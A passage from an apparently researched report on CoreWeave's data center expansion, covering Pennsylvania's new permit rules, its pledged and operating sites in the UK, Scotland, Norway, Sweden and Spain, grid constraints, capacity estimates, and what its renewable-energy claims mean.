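On August 18, 2026, Pennsylvania Governor Josh Shapiro signed an executive order that removed data centers from the state's fast-track permit program. Stanciuc (2026), in *Pennsylvania just made itself one of the hardest US states to build*, reports that under the order, the state's environmental department will not start reviewing a data center's permit application until the developer has every required local approval and has signed a binding agreement to follow the governor's standards. Those standards require developers to pay the full cost of any new power plants, lines and other infrastructure their projects need. State agencies may no longer sign nondisclosure agreements about data centers.

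The order probably makes little difference to Lancaster's first building. Construction had been under way for about a year, and the developers were already paying for grid upgrades. The order would affect the building only if it still needed a state permit that the department had not begun to review, such as one for its backup generators.

The order poses a greater risk to the later buildings. If they need new state permits, the requirement for local approvals would make the unresolved zoning appeal an obstacle at the state level too. The rule on power costs could also be expensive because it covers generation, while the $200 million the developers have described is for grid work. *What Pennsylvania’s data center rules mean for construction* (Obando, 2026) cites attorneys who said the order could slow projects in early development.

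By late October, none of the data center projects previously on the fast track had signed up to the new standards, according to Malone (2026), in *Shapiro’s pivot*. Developers may have been waiting for the November 3 governor's election, in which data centers were a campaign issue.

### On-site power and other new sites

Generating power on site is one way around a slow grid connection, but Lancaster's generators are for outages and tests, not its main supply. Columbia Law School expects them to run on diesel. CoreWeave planned to use on-site generation at another Chirisa property, in Volo, Illinois. In July 2024 the manufacturer Bloom Energy announced that its fuel cells, which turn gas into electricity without burning it, would power CoreWeave's computers there from the third quarter of 2025. It is unclear whether they have started running, so Volo doesn't show that CoreWeave can do without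 the grid.

Local opposition can delay a site whatever its power source. CoreWeave's plan for Hammond, Indiana, lapsed in June 2026. On December 3, CoreWeave announced that it intended to become a tenant of the proposed Lacy Lakeview Data District in Texas. Residents were already fighting the project, and Delahunty (2026), in *CoreWeave announces plans to move into Lacy Lakeview Data District*, reports that the company promised to be transparent with its neighbors. Lancaster's residents had complained that they learned about their data centers too late, so an early promise of openness may help in Texas, where the site has so far only been announced.

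## What has CoreWeave promised and opened in the UK, the Nordic countries and Spain?

CoreWeave announced most of its European expansion in money rather than megawatts. These pledges can cover chips, rent, salaries and offices, so they are less useful than contracted power for predicting what will be built. By late 2026, CoreWeave had running sites in England, Norway and Sweden, and a site in Spain whose opening date is unclear. Its Scottish project was still under construction in August, when the developer and its lenders last reported on it.

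### The UK pledges

In May 2024, CoreWeave (2024) made its first pledge, of £1 billion, for a European headquarters in London, new jobs and two data centers that would open that year, with further expansion in 2025. It gave no date for spending the full amount. In October 2024 it promised another £750 million, according to the UK government's *Tech Secretary welcomes foreign investment in UK data centres*, and described the UK as its second-largest investment after the United States.

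CoreWeave made its next pledge, of £1.5 billion, in September 2025 during President Trump's state visit. Capacity's *CoreWeave pledges £1.5bn to power sustainable UK AI innovation* (2025) put the company's UK total at £2.5 billion, although the three pledges add up to £3.25 billion. CoreWeave may have counted the £750 million as part of the later £1.5 billion, which would explain the lower total.

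The government's breakdown of the money also leaves out the £750 million. In a written answer to Parliament on March 30, 2026, AI minister Kanishka Narayan divided the £2.5 billion into £1 billion for the London office, jobs and computers at two English sites, and £1.5 billion for Scotland. He was asked how many new data centers CoreWeave's investment had produced, but gave no number. Four days earlier, in another written answer, he declined to say whether the money was for construction, equipment or leased space, because the government does not publish commercially sensitive details.

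CoreWeave has probably not constructed any new buildings in England. Beeson (2025), in *CoreWeave’s initial UK data centers are now operational*, reports that the Crawley site, with Digital Realty, went live in October 2024 and the London Docklands site, with Global Switch, in December. Both partners rent out space in their own data centers, so CoreWeave most likely installed its Nvidia H200 chips as a colocation tenant. That would also explain how it opened two sites within eight months of the pledge.

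CoreWeave therefore kept its promise for 2024, although it had already listed the two data centers among its openings in a June announcement that year. There is less evidence of the expansion planned for 2025. When asked in March 2026, Narayan named no running UK site other than Crawley and Docklands, and CoreWeave does not appear to have disclosed how many megawatts either one uses.

### The Scottish project

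CoreWeave's partner in Scotland is DataVita, which runs a data center in North Lanarkshire, east of Glasgow. DIGIT, a technology news site, reported in September 2025 that CoreWeave chose Scotland for its plentiful renewable energy.

In January 2026 the UK government named the area an AI Growth Zone, a status meant to speed up planning and access to power. The benefits include priority access to the grid and, from April 2027, a discount on electricity of up to £24 per megawatt-hour, according to the law firm CMS's *Scotland's first AI Growth Zone announced*. The discount would save a data center drawing a constant 100 MW up to £21 million a year.

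DataVita plans to build far more than CoreWeave has leased. Scottish Financial Review's *DataVita AI Zone aims for £8bn investment, 3,400 jobs* (2026) describes 500 MW of data centers and more than 1 GW of renewable generation connected to them by private wires. The UK government's *More than 3,400 jobs and targeted support for local communities* instead gives 500 MW as the capacity of the on-site generation, which DataVita hoped to build within four years. DataVita itself supplied the estimates of £8.2 billion in investment and 3,400 jobs. The zone keeps its status only if it meets agreed milestones.

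The part under contract consists of two buildings, DV1 and DV3. DV1, a 100,000-square-foot data center, opened in 2016, according to Woolgar Hunter's *DataVita 1*. DataVita is expanding DV1 and building DV3. CoreWeave has leased the full capacity of both for 15 years, according to the National Wealth Fund's *DataVita secures £300 million for data centre rollout* (2026).

The fund, a state-owned investor, also made the financing possible by guaranteeing £202 million of DataVita's borrowing. The guarantee covers 80% of the loans from three commercial banks, so taxpayers would bear most of those banks' losses if DataVita defaulted. The publicly owned Scottish National Investment Bank lent £35 million without a guarantee. This public support goes to DataVita, CoreWeave's landlord, but it helps CoreWeave get buildings it does not have to finance.

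Neither lender gave the buildings' capacity in megawatts, but the costs allow a rough estimate. The loans total about £300 million ($410 million), enough to build about 35 MW at the $11 million to $12 million per megawatt that Core Scientific quotes in the United States. DataVita may be adding its own money, so the capacity could be higher. If CoreWeave spent its whole £1.5 billion on equipment, at the $26.5 million per megawatt implied by Epoch AI's estimates for Denton and Marble, it could equip nearly 80 MW. These figures suggest that CoreWeave has signed for roughly 7% to 16% of the planned 500 MW.

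In August 2026 DataVita's managing director, Danny Quinn, said that work was well advanced and the first building would be complete by the end of the year. The UK government's *Lanarkshire AI Growth Zone secures £300 million investment* described the zone as on track to be among the first to receive advanced chips, which suggests that CoreWeave had not yet installed any and that its contracted Scottish capacity was not yet running.

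### Where will Lanarkshire's power come from?

In January 2026 the government said the zone would draw its energy from on-site renewables. By August it was saying instead that renewables would "overwhelmingly" meet the site's needs because of Scotland's low-carbon energy mix, which means electricity from the public grid.

Between those two statements, The Guardian investigated the project. It found that the project had misrepresented its renewable infrastructure and that officials and developers had acknowledged problems with the power supply in private correspondence, according to CMS's *Scotland’s AI data centre ambitions face potential pause* (2026). Data Centre Magazine's *What is CoreWeave and DataVita's AI Data Centre Challenge?* reports that the government told the newspaper the site would connect to the grid. DataVita's application for Growth Zone status might show what the company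 originally proposed, but the Scottish Government withheld it as commercially sensitive in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Growth Zone correspondence* (2026).

Even the original plan would have needed power from the grid. British onshore wind farms average roughly 25% to 30% of their maximum output over a year, and solar farms about 10%. One gigawatt of wind would therefore average 250 to 300 MW, too little to run a 500 MW campus around the clock, and would supply almost nothing on a calm night.

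Scottish politics may also delay the rest of the campus. CMS reports that the Scottish National Party passed a motion that could lead to a freeze on data centers. Supporters argue that the 24 very large projects in development would together need more than 1.5 times Scotland's peak electricity demand. A freeze could hold up projects without planning permission, so it threatens DataVita's later buildings more than the two it is already working on.

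### Grid access in London and Scotland

Scotland has more wind power than its grid can carry. Data Centre Magazine cites an estimate by the energy data company Montel that Scottish wind farms received about £343 million in 2025 for reducing their output. A data center on the wind farms' side of the grid bottleneck could use some of the electricity they would otherwise not generate. Energy minister Michael Shanks made this argument in January 2026, in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Renewable Energy* (2026), and the government offers its price discounts for the same reason. London has the customers but no such surplus nearby. When CoreWeave opened its headquarters there, Intrator called the city an important AI hub.

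Spare generation does not guarantee a quick connection, however. Clinton Hasell told a UK Parliament committee that developers were waiting up to 15 years for firm grid offers. His figure was for the whole country, so it doesn't show whether the wait is shorter in Lanarkshire than in London. Developers in Scotland also need transformers, which take an average of 128 weeks to arrive and sometimes more than four years, according to Data Centre Magazine. Scotland's network companies are buying the same equipment for their own upgrades, and their long-term contracts put them ahead of a developer with a single order.

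CoreWeave started in existing data centers in both England and Scotland. Crawley, Docklands and DV1 presumably had grid connections before it arrived, like the former crypto mines in the United States. The later Lanarkshire buildings will be a better test of whether Scotland's surplus wind power can get a large site connected to the grid sooner.

### Norway and Sweden

In June 2024, CoreWeave pledged $2.2 billion for three data centers in Norway, Sweden and Spain, all to open by the end of 2025. It said it had designed its European network for fast responses and data sovereignty, which lets customers keep their data under the laws of their own region. Neither goal explains why it chose a small place in southern Norway for one of the sites.

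Electricity and climate better explain that choice. Norway gets nearly all its electricity from hydropower, which is usually cheap and available day and night. Cool air reduces the energy needed for cooling, which leaves more of a site's grid connection for computers. A 50 MW connection supports 40 MW of IT power at a PUE of 1.25, but about 45 MW at 1.1. Training a model can take weeks, so slightly higher network latency matters little.

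The Norwegian site is at Øvrebø, on a campus owned by Bulk Infrastructure. Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Norway* estimates that the site has 42 MW of IT power and 51,000 H100-equivalents, at a capital cost of $1.6 billion. Bulk had promised to have CoreWeave's chips running by summer 2025, and a satellite image from that July shows a building that appears to be in operation, so the site probably opened on time. CoreWeave had again joined a project already under way, since Bulk had started construction by January 2024, five months before CoreWeave announced its plans for Norway.

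Epoch AI assumes that CoreWeave leases the whole building, because Bulk's announced expansion was a 42 MW facility. If another tenant has part of it, CoreWeave's share is smaller.

At $26.5 million per megawatt, the equipment at Øvrebø would have cost about $1.1 billion, or half of the $2.2 billion pledged for the three countries. That leaves an average of about $550 million each for Sweden and Spain, enough to equip about 20 MW in each. CoreWeave did not give the location, landlord or size of the first Swedish site when it made the pledge, so the promise for Sweden is much harder to check.

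CoreWeave's second move in Sweden, which is better documented, was a colocation agreement with Conapto, a Swedish data center operator, announced in June 2026. Telecompaper's *CoreWeave expands AI cloud capacity in Sweden with Conapto deal* reports that the agreement covers two campuses in Stockholm and that the first capacity was already live at one, Stockholm 4 South. CoreWeave avoided another missed date by announcing the deal after that capacity was running. Stockholm suits inference better than a remote site because many Swedish customers are close by.

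The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Expands Swedish Presence with Conapto Data Center Deal* reports that the agreement brought CoreWeave's European total to eight data centers. That total probably includes sites that were not yet running. The two sites in England, one in Norway, one in Spain and three in Sweden (the first site and the two Stockholm campuses) make seven, though only one Stockholm campus was reported live. The eighth may be Lanarkshire, which was unfinished.

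### Spain

CoreWeave's Spanish site is in Barcelona, in a data center owned by the property company Merlin and the data center operator Edged. It reportedly has 10,224 H200 chips. If each server holds eight chips and uses about 10 kW, the servers would need about 13 MW, not counting storage and network equipment. An H200 performs about as many operations per second as an H100, so Barcelona would have roughly a fifth of Øvrebø's computing power.

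In June 2024 CoreWeave promised Nvidia's Blackwell chips for its European expansion, so the older H200s in Barcelona suggest that it equipped the site early, although they do not prove that the site met the December 2025 deadline. Barcelona is in the European Union and close to customers in southern Europe. It is warmer than Norway and has no comparable supply of hydropower, so data rules and customers probably mattered more there than electricity.

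### What stands behind "100% renewable"?

CoreWeave promised 100% renewable energy for the three sites in its June 2024 pledge, and it makes the same claim for Crawley and Docklands. The Energy Mag repeats the claim for the Stockholm campuses. These announcements do not identify the energy contracts, which matter because "renewable" can describe three different arrangements.

A private wire connects a wind or solar farm directly to the data center, as DataVita proposed in Lanarkshire. A power purchase agreement commits the buyer to purchase a particular plant's output for years, often before the plant is built, so it can help finance new generation. The weakest arrangement is buying certificates, such as the renewable energy credits that Lancaster's developers may use. These certificates, which European companies call guarantees of origin, may come from dams that have operated for decades.

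In Norway the difference is small because the grid is almost entirely hydroelectric. Sweden's grid also has low emissions, but nuclear plants supply a substantial share, so "100% renewable" there depends on a contract or certificates. The claim is least informative for the English sites, because gas plants still generate much of Britain's electricity and a colocation tenant usually gets its power through the landlord. Without a named wind or solar farm, CoreWeave's claim for Crawley and Docklands is best read as describing the electricity it or its landlords buy, not which power plants are running while its chips are in use.

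Conapto's campuses feed their waste heat into Stockholm's district heating system, where it can replace other fuel regardless of how the campuses' electricity is generated. In Lanarkshire, using waste heat to warm a nearby hospital is only an idea to explore once the site is fully running.

### How much of the power outside the US is in Europe?

CoreWeave reports more than 1.3 GW of contracted power outside the United States, up from more than 1 GW previously. This is about 28% of its total contracted power and includes Canada, India and Indonesia as well as Europe.

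Europe's share is probably much smaller, judging by the known sites. Øvrebø, Barcelona and the two Scottish buildings total roughly 90 to 135 MW on the estimates above. CoreWeave has not disclosed the capacity of the two English sites, the first Swedish site or the two Stockholm campuses. Even if each of those five were as large as Øvrebø, Europe would have only 300 to 345 MW, about a quarter of the power outside the United States. The share would be higher if CoreWeave has signed for more capacity in Spain than the Barcelona site.

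The table below separates pledges, signed capacity and running sites, using the latest reported status of each.

| Country | Pledged | Signed | Running |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | £2.5 billion in the official total, plus £750 million that the total does not explain | Crawley; London Docklands; all of DV1 and DV3 in Lanarkshire for 15 years | Crawley since October 2024 and Docklands since December 2024; Lanarkshire unfinished in August 2026 |
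| Norway | One site by the end of 2025, from a shared $2.2 billion | Øvrebø, estimated at 42 MW of IT power | Øvrebø since about July 2025 |
| Sweden | One site by the end of 2025, from the same $2.2 billion | First site, size undisclosed; two Conapto campuses in Stockholm | Stockholm 4 South by June 2026; opening date of the first site unclear |
| Spain | One site by the end of 2025, from the same $2.2 billion | Barcelona, about 13 MW for the servers | 10,224 H200 chips reported; opening date unclear |
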